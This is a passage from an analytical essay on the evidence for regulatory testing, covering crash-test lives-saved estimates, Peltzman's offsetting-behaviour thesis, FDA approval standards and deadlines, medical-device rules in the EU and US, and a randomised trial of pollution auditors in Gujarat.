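The evidence on penalties is less clear. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) compared the gap between tested and actual fuel use in several markets from 2001 to 2014, and found that it grew most in Europe and comparatively little in the United States. It attributed the smaller American increase to fines for misstating fuel economy, and noted that the European Union had no central authority that could impose fines or order recalls. But American rules were also much more explicit about how to prepare and test a car, so fines may not explain the whole difference.

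Fines did not deter Volkswagen in the United States, even though General Motors had already paid $11 million there over the Cadillacs. By 2019 Volkswagen had paid about $25 billion in American fines and compensation. But a company that expects to escape detection has little reason to fear even a penalty that large, and a laboratory test alone had almost no chance of detecting the cheating. Contag and colleagues later ran an automated search of 926 versions of engine software and found possible defeat devices in 406. However, they already knew how the device they were looking for worked, and they regard checking complex software for an unknown one as a difficult and unsolved problem.

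## How many lives car testing has saved

In June 2026 IIHS estimated that its own crash tests had saved 48,352 lives in the United States between 1999 and 2024 (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*). Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan all work for IIHS, and no journal had reviewed the paper when it came out.

The number depends on assuming that people in good-rated cars died less often because of the designs the tests measure, and that makers would not have improved those designs without the tests.

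### The formula

For each test and each year, Schumacher and colleagues calculated:

lives saved = F × E × (Gₜ − G₀) / (1 − E × Gₜ)

F is the number of people who died that year in rated vehicles, in the kind of crash that the test represents. G₀ is the share of rated vehicles with a good rating in the first year, and Gₜ is the share in year t. E is the effectiveness of a good rating:

E = 1 − (deaths per registered vehicle rated good / deaths per registered vehicle with a lower rating)

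Suppose that 1,000 people died in a year, that the effectiveness E is 0.19, and that the share of vehicles rated good has risen from 20 to 90 percent. If no vehicle had been rated good, 1,000 / (1 − 0.19 × 0.9), or about 1,206 people, would have died. If the share had stayed at 20 percent, 1,206 × (1 − 0.19 × 0.2), or about 1,160, would have died. The rise in good ratings therefore saved about 160 lives. The result depends heavily on E, since an E of 0.44 gives about 510 lives saved.

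| Test | Lives saved, belted | Lives saved, unbelted | E, belted | E, unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 7,831 | 17,089 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2,015 | 1,577 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 39 | 146 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Side | 11,311 | 6,913 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Roof strength | 265 | 1,167 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

### Differences between drivers

Deaths per registered vehicle depend on drivers as well as cars, but Schumacher and colleagues did not adjust for the driver's age or sex, or the vehicle's weight or type. Good-rated cars tend to be newer, because good ratings became more common over time. The formula's estimate of the rating's effect therefore includes the effect of anything else that makes newer cars or their drivers safer.

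The figures for people not wearing seat belts are the hardest to believe. Unbelted people account for 17,089 of the 24,920 lives that the moderate-overlap test is credited with saving, although the test uses belted dummies. A cabin that keeps its shape can help an unbelted driver too, but it's not obvious why a good rating should be more than twice as effective for unbelted people as for belted ones.

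Differences in seat belt use could explain much of this. Schumacher and colleagues found that people in lower-rated vehicles wore belts less often, so they calculated E separately for belted and unbelted people. But their formula divides deaths by registered vehicles, and registrations don't record belt use. If they used the same denominator for both groups, a model whose occupants nearly always wear belts would have few unbelted deaths, however poorly it protected unbelted occupants.

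An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a good rating cuts everyone's risk of death by 23 percent, and that 11 percent of people in good-rated cars go without belts, compared with 15 percent in other cars. The formula then gives:

E for belted people = 1 − 0.77 × (0.89 / 0.85) = 0.19

E for unbelted people = 1 − 0.77 × (0.11 / 0.15) = 0.44

In the published figures for the moderate-overlap test, a modest difference in belt use could produce the whole gap between the two groups. If effectiveness were 23 percent for everyone, the estimate of lives saved by the test would be roughly 17,000 instead of 25,000. The figures don't show whether belt use actually differed that much.

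The paper's sensitivity checks don't settle the matter, because they all rely on the same unadjusted death rates. Before separating the deaths by belt use, Schumacher and colleagues estimated that between 50,349 and 55,149 lives were saved, depending on whether they limited the comparison to vehicles with airbags and electronic stability control, and from which model year. Separating the deaths reduced their preferred estimate from 52,937 to 48,352, but they also had to drop deaths for which belt use was unknown, which by itself lowers the total.

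Schumacher and colleagues reply that most of their effects are close to those in earlier studies that did adjust for drivers and vehicles. This defence is fair for the side test. Teoh and Lund found in 2011 that drivers of good-rated vehicles had a 70 percent lower risk of death in side crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. The risk was 64 percent lower in acceptable vehicles and 49 percent lower in marginal ones. If the three lower grades were equally common, a good rating would cut the risk by about 52 percent relative to the three combined, which is between the new estimates of 47 and 58 percent.

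The defence is weaker for the driver-side small-overlap test, where the new estimates are 20 and 25 percent and the adjusted one was 12 percent. The paper calls its figures "slightly higher", but they should be lower. The adjusted study compared vehicles rated good with those rated poor, while the new paper compares good-rated vehicles with all lower-rated ones, many of which were nearly as safe. With equal numbers in each lower grade, the adjusted results imply only about 7 percent for the new paper's comparison.

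The denominators also differ. The adjusted study counted deaths per driver in a frontal crash, whereas deaths per registered vehicle also fall when cars crash less often. Many cars with a good small-overlap rating probably had automatic braking too, and lives saved because the brakes prevented a crash should not be counted as a benefit of a crashworthiness test. With an effectiveness of 7 percent, the driver-side test would have saved about 1,000 people rather than 3,592. This hardly changes the total, because the test accounts for a small part of it.

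### Would makers have improved their cars anyway?

The formula assumes that without the tests, the share of good-rated vehicles would have stayed at its starting level. If half the increase would have happened anyway, the estimate falls by half, to about 24,000.

Schumacher and colleagues defend the assumption mainly by pointing to timing. Makers usually improve most in the first years of a test. NHTSA's frontal ratings were well over a decade old when IIHS began its own, so makers had already responded to them. NHTSA began side ratings with model year 1997, and IIHS began its own in 2003. When NHTSA later added a test against a pole, about 90 percent of IIHS-rated vehicles already had a good side rating. Schumacher and colleagues add that IIHS measures how far a crash pushes the structure into the cabin, which NHTSA's ratings do not include.

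The timing makes it less likely that NHTSA's ratings caused the improvements, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Euro NCAP started a similar offset frontal test in 1997, and makers that sold the same model in Europe and North America had to prepare for both tests. Engineers may also have found better ways to build cars regardless of what the tests required.

The government also proposed stricter side-impact requirements in May 2004, less than two years after IIHS began its side test, and finalised them in 2007. Carmakers met them by fitting side airbags, which also helped cars earn a good IIHS rating. The evidence of effectiveness is stronger for the side test than for the other four tests, but it is hard to say how much credit IIHS should get for the 18,224 lives attributed to the test.

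Carmakers' redesigns give good reason to think that the small-overlap tests changed cars, but the two versions of the test together account for only 8 percent of the estimated lives saved.

Some omissions instead lower the estimate of lives saved. Schumacher and colleagues left out IIHS's ratings of headlights and crash prevention, as well as unrated vehicles, which may have improved along with the rated ones. From model year 2008, they also compared only vehicles with side airbags, although the side test had probably encouraged carmakers to fit them.

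IIHS (2026) announced the result as nearly 50,000 lives saved and a "nearly 900-fold return on investment". It calculated the return by dividing $538 billion, the official value of those lives, by $600 million in funding from insurers. Even if the tests had caused only 1 percent of the benefit, that share would have been worth about nine times the funding. But the calculation leaves out what makers and buyers paid for stronger structures and extra equipment, so it doesn't show whether the safer cars were worth their cost.

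### NHTSA's count and the role of standards

NHTSA estimated in a 2024 report by Kahane and Simons that vehicle safety technology as a whole saved 40,348 lives in 2019 alone, about half of them through seat belts. The IIHS estimate averages fewer than 2,000 lives a year, though it rises over time as good-rated cars become more common. The two estimates can't be added, because NHTSA's includes lives saved by side airbags and other equipment that also improved IIHS ratings.

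The method starts with the number of people who died in modern cars and calculates how many more would have died without each piece of equipment. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, which explains an earlier version of the method, gives the example of 381 belted drivers who died in frontal collisions in cars with airbags. Without the airbags, 510 would have died. Without belts as well, 879 would have died, and if the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, the total would have been 1,000.

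Together, the three technologies saved 619 lives. Airbags account for 129 of them because Kahane removed the newest technology first. If airbags had come first and cut the original 1,000 deaths by the same 25.3 percent, they would account for 253. The order affects each technology's share but not the combined total.

Once NHTSA has counted the lives saved by side airbags, it can't count them again for the side ratings that encouraged makers to install them. According to Schumacher and colleagues, Kahane and Simons credited NCAP with saving lives only in its first few years, because after that its effect overlapped with other improvements already in the count. NHTSA's total therefore doesn't show how many lives NCAP has saved over its whole history.

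NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. That claim is too broad, because carmakers had installed some of the equipment voluntarily. In a companion report, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) attributed 63 percent of the value of the benefits to the government's requirements and 37 percent to voluntary installation. They also counted the cost of the equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry it. On that basis, benefits exceeded costs by about 16 to 1, which is still a very good return but far below the 900 to 1 that IIHS claims for its tests.

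The voluntary 37 percent is not an estimate of what ratings achieved, because a maker may install equipment early to get a good rating, because buyers ask for it, or because it expects the equipment to become mandatory. The mandatory 63 percent may also include improvements that ratings had first shown to be practical.

Carmakers have built stronger roofs than the law requires. A roof that only just met the 2009 federal standard would have earned a marginal rating from IIHS, and a good rating required a roof that could withstand four times the vehicle's weight. By 2022 virtually all the vehicles that IIHS tested reached that level. The law alone can't explain this, which suggests that the ratings had some influence, but it doesn't show how many lives they saved.

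### Whether people drive less carefully in safer cars

A car that protects people better may also encourage them to take more risks. This idea of a behavioural offset is older than federal car standards. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) quotes a passage from the late 1930s arguing that better brakes would not make driving safer, because drivers would learn how quickly they could stop and keep the same relative margin as before.

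Sam Peltzman, a University of Chicago economist who had earlier studied the 1962 drug law, used the idea to criticize regulation. The first federal rules required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other features. Peltzman reasoned that if these made crashes less harmful to drivers, drivers would accept more crashes so they could drive faster or pay less attention. People inside the car would keep some of the benefit, but pedestrians and cyclists would face the additional crashes with no extra protection.

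Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year. A new design cuts an occupant's risk of death in a crash by 20 percent, but drivers have 10 percent more crashes of every kind. About 70 occupants and 22 pedestrians now die. The total falls from 100 to 92, whereas it would have fallen to 84 if people had driven as before.

Peltzman concluded that the actual offset was complete. He compared the death rate after the rules took effect with an estimate of what it would have been without them. Chicago Booth Review (2016) quotes him as saying that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". The summary of Peltzman (1975) in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* is more cautious, describing the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

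A weakness of Peltzman's method is that the result depends on a forecast of how many people would have died without the rules, based on past relations between deaths and factors such as income. If the forecast is too low, rules that saved lives can appear to have had no effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found that seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants.

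Later studies that also used national death figures mostly found a smaller offset or none. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from the equipment appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no evidence of an offset. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper) used a broader model, but its estimates of the offset were imprecise.

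Drivers of cars with good crash ratings seem unlikely to take enough extra risks to cancel the whole safety benefit. They can feel better brakes but not a reinforced door pillar, so they would have to know about the rating and remember it while driving. The IIHS estimate already includes part of any increase in risky driving, because deaths per registered vehicle rise if people in good-rated cars crash more often. It would leave out any additional pedestrians or people in other cars killed in those crashes.

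Drivers notice driver-assistance systems much more easily, because the systems warn them or brake for them. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) measured the effect of these systems after drivers had adjusted to them. They combined all Texas vehicle registrations from 2010 to 2018 with police accident records, so their data included cars that never crashed. This avoids Maheshri and Winston's main objection to earlier crash research.

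They used the fact that makers introduced the systems on different versions of a model in different years. The most expensive Acura MDX got them in model year 2015, the middle version in 2018 and the cheapest not at all during the period. Maheshri and colleagues estimated:

expected accidents = exp(β × system available + effect of the version in that calendar year + effect of the model year in that calendar year)

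The other two effects are specific to each model. They remove lasting differences between buyers of expensive and cheap versions, and changes that affect every version from a given model year. This leaves the change in accidents when one version gets the systems and another does not.

Vehicles with the systems available had 14 percent fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11 percent fewer multi-vehicle accidents. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimated change in fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero, but the plausible range ran from a 22 percent fall to a 28 percent rise.

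These are net effects, so they include any change in how people drove. They show that such changes did not cancel the benefit for most kinds of accident, but not how much of it they offset. Maheshri and colleagues also checked whether people drove fewer miles once the systems were available, and found no sign of a drop large enough to explain the result.

The estimates could still be too high if careful people chose the expensive version because it had the systems. The mix of buyers changed slightly when the systems arrived, for example towards more educated and married people, but most of the differences were below 5 percent. The study also measured whether the systems were available rather than whether each car had them, which probably makes the effect look smaller. Maheshri and colleagues did not study whether ratings encouraged carmakers to offer the systems.

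Systems that take over more of the driving may cause a larger offset, because they give people a reason to stop watching the road. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Two crashes can't show how common such overreliance is. The board called for stricter performance standards and better monitoring of drivers' attention.

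## Approval before sale of drugs and medical devices

A drug regulator's power to keep a product off the market can prevent more harm than a crash rating can. This power can also cause harm, because people who need a good drug have to wait while the regulator decides, and can't get it at all if the regulator wrongly rejects it.

### Admitting a bad drug and delaying a good one

FDA reviewers reanalyse the maker's trial data, usually including records for individual patients. They check whether patients who took the drug did better than those who took a placebo or an existing treatment, and whether the benefit justifies the side effects. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5 percent chance of producing such a good result. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, which a useless drug would achieve about once in 1,600 attempts (0.025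 × 0.025), though it often accepts less evidence for serious diseases. The agency can approve the drug for particular uses, add warnings, require further studies after sale, or refuse until the maker supplies better evidence.

The agency can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by rejecting or delaying one that works. For a given set of data, a stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Larger trials make wrongful approvals and rejections less likely, but patients have to wait while the maker runs them.

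The harm from delaying a useful drug is much harder to see than the harm from approving an unsafe one. When a drug injures people, doctors can often identify the patients, and politicians can ask who approved it. When a patient dies while a useful drug is under review, the death is attributed to the disease, and the family may never hear of the drug. Nobody can estimate the loss without knowing how well the drug works, and nobody ever finds that out if a company abandons the drug because the trials would cost too much. Covid-19 vaccines were an exception, because the whole world was waiting for them. *Peltzman Revisited*, a paper on the costs of FDA regulation, found that accelerated approval of the vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

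### What happened to new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA found, within 180 days, that the maker had not shown it to be safe. In Senate hearings that began in 1959, critics accused drug companies of using heavy promotion to sell minor variants of old drugs at high prices. A former medical director of a drug company testified that the industry marketed many of its failures.

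The hearings alone might not have produced a law. Then reports came from Europe that mothers who had taken the drug thalidomide were having babies with severe deformities. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, but its maker had distributed it to some American doctors for experimental use, which the government barely regulated. Public alarm helped the 1962 amendments pass in Congress. They gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the time limit on its reviews. They also required makers to prove that a drug worked, although this requirement was not needed to keep thalidomide off the market.

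The economist Sam Peltzman, who later criticised car safety rules, examined the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973). The number of new drugs had fallen sharply:

| New drugs per year | 1951–62 | 1963–70 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 41.5 | 16.1 |
| Other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing ones | 297.9 | 94.4 |

Peltzman needed to know how many new drugs there would have been without the law. He assumed that companies want more drugs to sell when the market grows, and introduce fewer when many are already available. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated:

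new chemical entities in a year = −2,990 + 471 × log(prescriptions) + 46 × log(spending on doctors) − 0.67 × (chemical entities introduced since 1945)

The figures for prescriptions and spending on doctors are three-year averages, centred two years earlier to allow for development time. The equation predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman concluded that the law explained the whole decline.

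He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money that patients had saved by not buying useless ones. The loss was much larger, and he estimated that the law's net effect was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he found that the law had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs.

The forecast is a weak point, as it was in his work on cars. He estimated the equation from only 15 years of data. If the market grows steadily, the equation implies about seven additional chemical entities for each 1 percent rise in prescriptions (471 × 0.01 / 0.67). But prescriptions can rise for reasons unrelated to the need for new drugs, such as the government health insurance for elderly and poor Americans that began in the mid-1960s. Chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries, and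 thalidomide could have made companies more cautious even without a new law.

A comparison with Britain answers some of these objections. In 1960–61 the United States had 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain, but in 1966–71 it had 0.52 times as many. A shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries, and so should general caution after thalidomide, which had been on sale in Britain. The law probably caused a large part of the American decline, though the comparison does not show how valuable the missing drugs would have been.

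Peltzman's estimate of their value is harder to accept. He based it mainly on market demand, which reflected what doctors prescribed, and supporters of the law believed that drug advertising misled doctors. He reached the same conclusion when he repeated the calculation with expert evaluations of drugs, but that answers the objection only to the extent that those evaluations were right.

The FDA also had to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. Expert panels assembled by the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence for each. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of these products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Nearly a third therefore failed the standard, though "ineffective" can mean that nobody had produced adequate evidence.

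This does not directly contradict Peltzman. The review covered all kinds of products, while his analysis focused on new chemical entities, which included nearly all the important advances. Most new products before 1962 were combinations or copies of existing drugs, and about 200 fewer of these were introduced each year after the law changed. If the missing products would have been ineffective as often as those in the review, the law kept about 65 useless products a year off the market. It may well have done that and also deprived patients of some valuable new drugs.

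### What faster reviews did

In 1992 Congress tried to reduce delay with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug makers began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. It had six months to review drugs that promised a significant improvement and twelve months for others, which Congress shortened to ten months in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for 90 percent of applications or risk losing the fees. These deadlines made one kind of delay easy to observe.

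Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the fall, or nearly seven months per drug, to the fee laws.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated what patients gained from faster drug reviews under the fee laws. They used drug sales to calculate the economic value of earlier access, which they converted into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated the harm from drugs that were submitted under those laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even if faster reviews had caused every withdrawal and the drugs had helped no one, the loss would have been about 56,000 life-years.

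Philipson and colleagues call this an extreme upper bound, but it covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale, including any that would have carried a stronger warning after a slower review. The estimated gain also depends on sales reflecting what a drug is worth to patients. Congress passed the 1962 law because people doubted that they do.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, thought that the deadlines might lead to hurried decisions. He and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. FDA staff found errors in their data, and Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five boxed warnings, the most serious kind that a drug label can carry. He replied that the agency's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between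 FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives both sets of figures for the share of drugs that later received such a warning or left the market:

| | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the difference from almost five times to three times. A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by showing that the deadlines had changed the timing of FDA approvals. For drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate among applications still pending was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its month-six level. There was no similar pattern before the deadlines were introduced.

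Carpenter and colleagues then looked at drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suggest that reviewers under pressure had too little time to settle the warnings and the plans for managing risks.

Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the agency, was among those who disagreed. *Time Enough for Safety*, which he wrote with Schick and Lanthier, reported that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious factors that could explain the link. After they corrected the data and added such factors, the link was no longer statistically significant. They were defending their own agency's decisions, but Carpenter had already had to correct his data once, and withdrawals are so rare that a few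 cases can change the result.

Other research supports Carpenter. A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues, described in Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, looked at drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found more safety problems after approvals close to a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that those drugs were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. This is useful evidence because the time of year doesn't itself make a drug more dangerous, although regulators might leave their most difficult cases until the end of the year.

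Difficult cases could explain part of the American result too. Reviewers can approve a clearly good drug early but need until the deadline to decide on a doubtful one. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety problems among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in less than 200 days, so a short review is not dangerous in itself.

Philipson's and Carpenter's findings can both be true, because Philipson and colleagues asked whether patients as a whole gained from faster reviews, whereas Carpenter compared drugs within the faster system. If haste caused the whole difference in Carpenter's corrected figures, then without the deadlines about 4 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline would have had serious problems, instead of 13. The deadlines would then have caused problems with about 9 drugs out of 314, while patients got most of the 314 months earlier. Whether the deadlines did more good than harm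 depends on how many people took the 9 drugs and how badly they were hurt. Carpenter and colleagues associate the safety problems with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths, but they accept that the deadlines may still have had net benefits.

If haste does cause harm, the FDA could keep most of the benefit of speed by treating deadlines more flexibly. Carpenter and colleagues note that it began to follow them less strictly in 2008.

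### Harm that appears after approval

A careful review can't find a side effect that didn't occur in the trials. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. The chance that a trial with 1,000 patients on the drug includes no case at all is

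(1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 82 percent

If a million people then take the drug, about 200 will have liver failure. The trial may also end before slower harms appear.

Downing and colleagues counted the safety problems that emerged after approval in the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, there were 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which are public notices from the agency about a newly recognised risk (Healio, 2017). These affected 32 percent of the drugs. For half of the affected drugs, the first problem took more than 4.2 years to appear.

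Not all of these were approval errors. A drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm, and the warning helps doctors use it properly. Withdrawals are much rarer. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, found 78 drugs that the FDA withdrew between 1955 and 2026, and another 88 that makers discontinued.

A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs after approval and to require new studies. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 to see whether the law made a difference (*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, 2026). By the end of 2024, the FDA had taken safety action on 130 of them, or 23 percent. This is lower than Downing's 32 percent partly because many of the newer drugs had been on sale for less time.

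Doernberg and colleagues therefore also compared drugs over the same period, their first five years on sale. The FDA acted on 20.7 percent of drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4 percent of those approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on in those five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. That is consistent with better monitoring, but it doesn't measure dangers that the FDA has still not found.

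### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Europe and the United States have tested the same devices under different rules. The FDA generally requires clinical evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective. Under the European rules that preceded the 2017 regulation, notified bodies paid by the makers asked for evidence that a device was safe and performed as intended, which a maker could often supply without a large trial.

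Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010. Of these, 206 also received US approval, and 63 percent of those had reached Europe first.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
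| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| With a later safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues estimated that those approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls of those approved first in the United States (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). This does not prove that American testing made devices safer, because makers may have taken their riskiest inventions to Europe, where they were easier to sell. The European group also includes 103 devices that never won American approval. The FDA might have refused some of these, which would be a success for stricter testing, but some makers may not have applied. Recalls also don't measure how many patients a device injured, and the comparison leaves out the benefit to Europeans of getting good devices sooner.

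Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh that benefit against the risk. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. European doctors could choose from more stents and got new ones earlier than American doctors did, but they had less evidence of how good a new stent was when it arrived.

Additional testing helps doctors avoid inferior stents, but it delays good ones and raises the cost of bringing stents to market. Grennan and Town modelled how doctors' choices changed as evidence accumulated, then used the model to simulate longer and shorter testing periods. They concluded that the American requirements for stents were close to optimal and that Europe would have gained from more testing.

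This result may not apply to other devices. A patient who can't yet get the newest stent usually gets an older one that also works, so delay does relatively little harm. It would do far more harm if the new device were the first treatment for a fatal condition.

### How strict approval should be

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict approval should be for different diseases. They replaced the usual 2.5 percent limit on the chance that a useless drug is approved with the limit that would minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. The harm from approving a useless drug is mainly its side effects, while the harm from rejecting a good one depends on how much suffering and death the disease causes, which they estimated from US data on the burden of disease.

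For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few effective treatments, they found that the FDA should accept about a 24 to 28 percent chance that a useless drug passes. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the best limit was a little over 1 percent, stricter than the usual standard.

A simplified version of the calculation, for a trial of fixed size, shows where such numbers come from. The regulator should approve a drug if its trial result, measured in standard errors, is above

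z = δ/2 + (1/δ) × ln[(p₀ × C₁) / (p₁ × C₂)]

Here p₀ is the probability that the drug is useless and p₁ the probability that it works. C₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug, C₂ is the harm from rejecting one that works, and δ is the average result for a working drug. A trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a working drug under the usual standard has a δ of 3.24.

For a cancer like that of the pancreas, suppose that half of the drugs tested work and that rejecting a good one does 20 times as much harm as approving a useless one. Both numbers are invented. The formula gives a z of 0.70, compared with 1.96 under the usual standard:

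| | Usual standard | Calculated standard |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs that pass | 2.5% | 24% |
| Working drugs that fail | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm per drug tested (C₁ = 1) | 1.01 | 0.18 |

The looser standard cuts the expected harm by more than 80 percent, because it hardly ever rejects a drug that works. If approving a useless drug were instead seven times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the limit would be about 1.3 percent, close to the result for prostate cancer.

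The best limit depends heavily on how many of the drugs work. If only one in ten does, the best limit in the pancreatic example falls from 24 to about 8.5 percent. A regulator that used 24 percent anyway would approve about 22 useless drugs for every 10 good ones. Insurers would then pay for useless drugs, and patients might spend their last months taking them instead of better ones. Companies would also have less reason to run trials large enough to show which drugs work.

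The FDA already relaxes its standard for some severe diseases. Under accelerated approval, it lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while trials continue. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs that took this route from 2011 to 2020. For their original use, 33 later gained full approval, 11 were withdrawn and 8 still had provisional approval. The FDA took some safety action on 36 of the 52, mostly by adding warnings less serious than a boxed warning. Provisional approval justifies a looser standard at the start because it makes a mistaken approval easier to reverse. But patients take the drug in the meantime, so the advantage depends on how quickly the company finishes its trials and whether the FDA acts on a bad result.

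## Who does the testing, and who pays them

A regulator that reviews evidence depends on whoever produced it, and in many regimes the maker chooses and pays the tester. The strongest study of how this affects the results is about factories rather than products. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

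### A randomised trial of factory auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit, because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Under the court's safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But judging by their prices, many auditors didn't seem to be doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

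The trial covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. For about half of them, chosen by lot, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it couldn't look for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
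- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Re-measuring one reading in five is a stronger check than it may seem. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents readings at ten factories has only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping all of them. To set the auditors' pay, the researchers calculated for each pollutant:

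error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

They then averaged the errors. Overstating one pollutant could cancel out understating another, so the formula penalised consistent bias more than carelessness.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories that had kept the usual arrangement. The auditors there did not expect these checks. The clearest results are for dust from boiler chimneys. The table shows the share of readings just under the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it).

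| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the dust limit, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80 percent.

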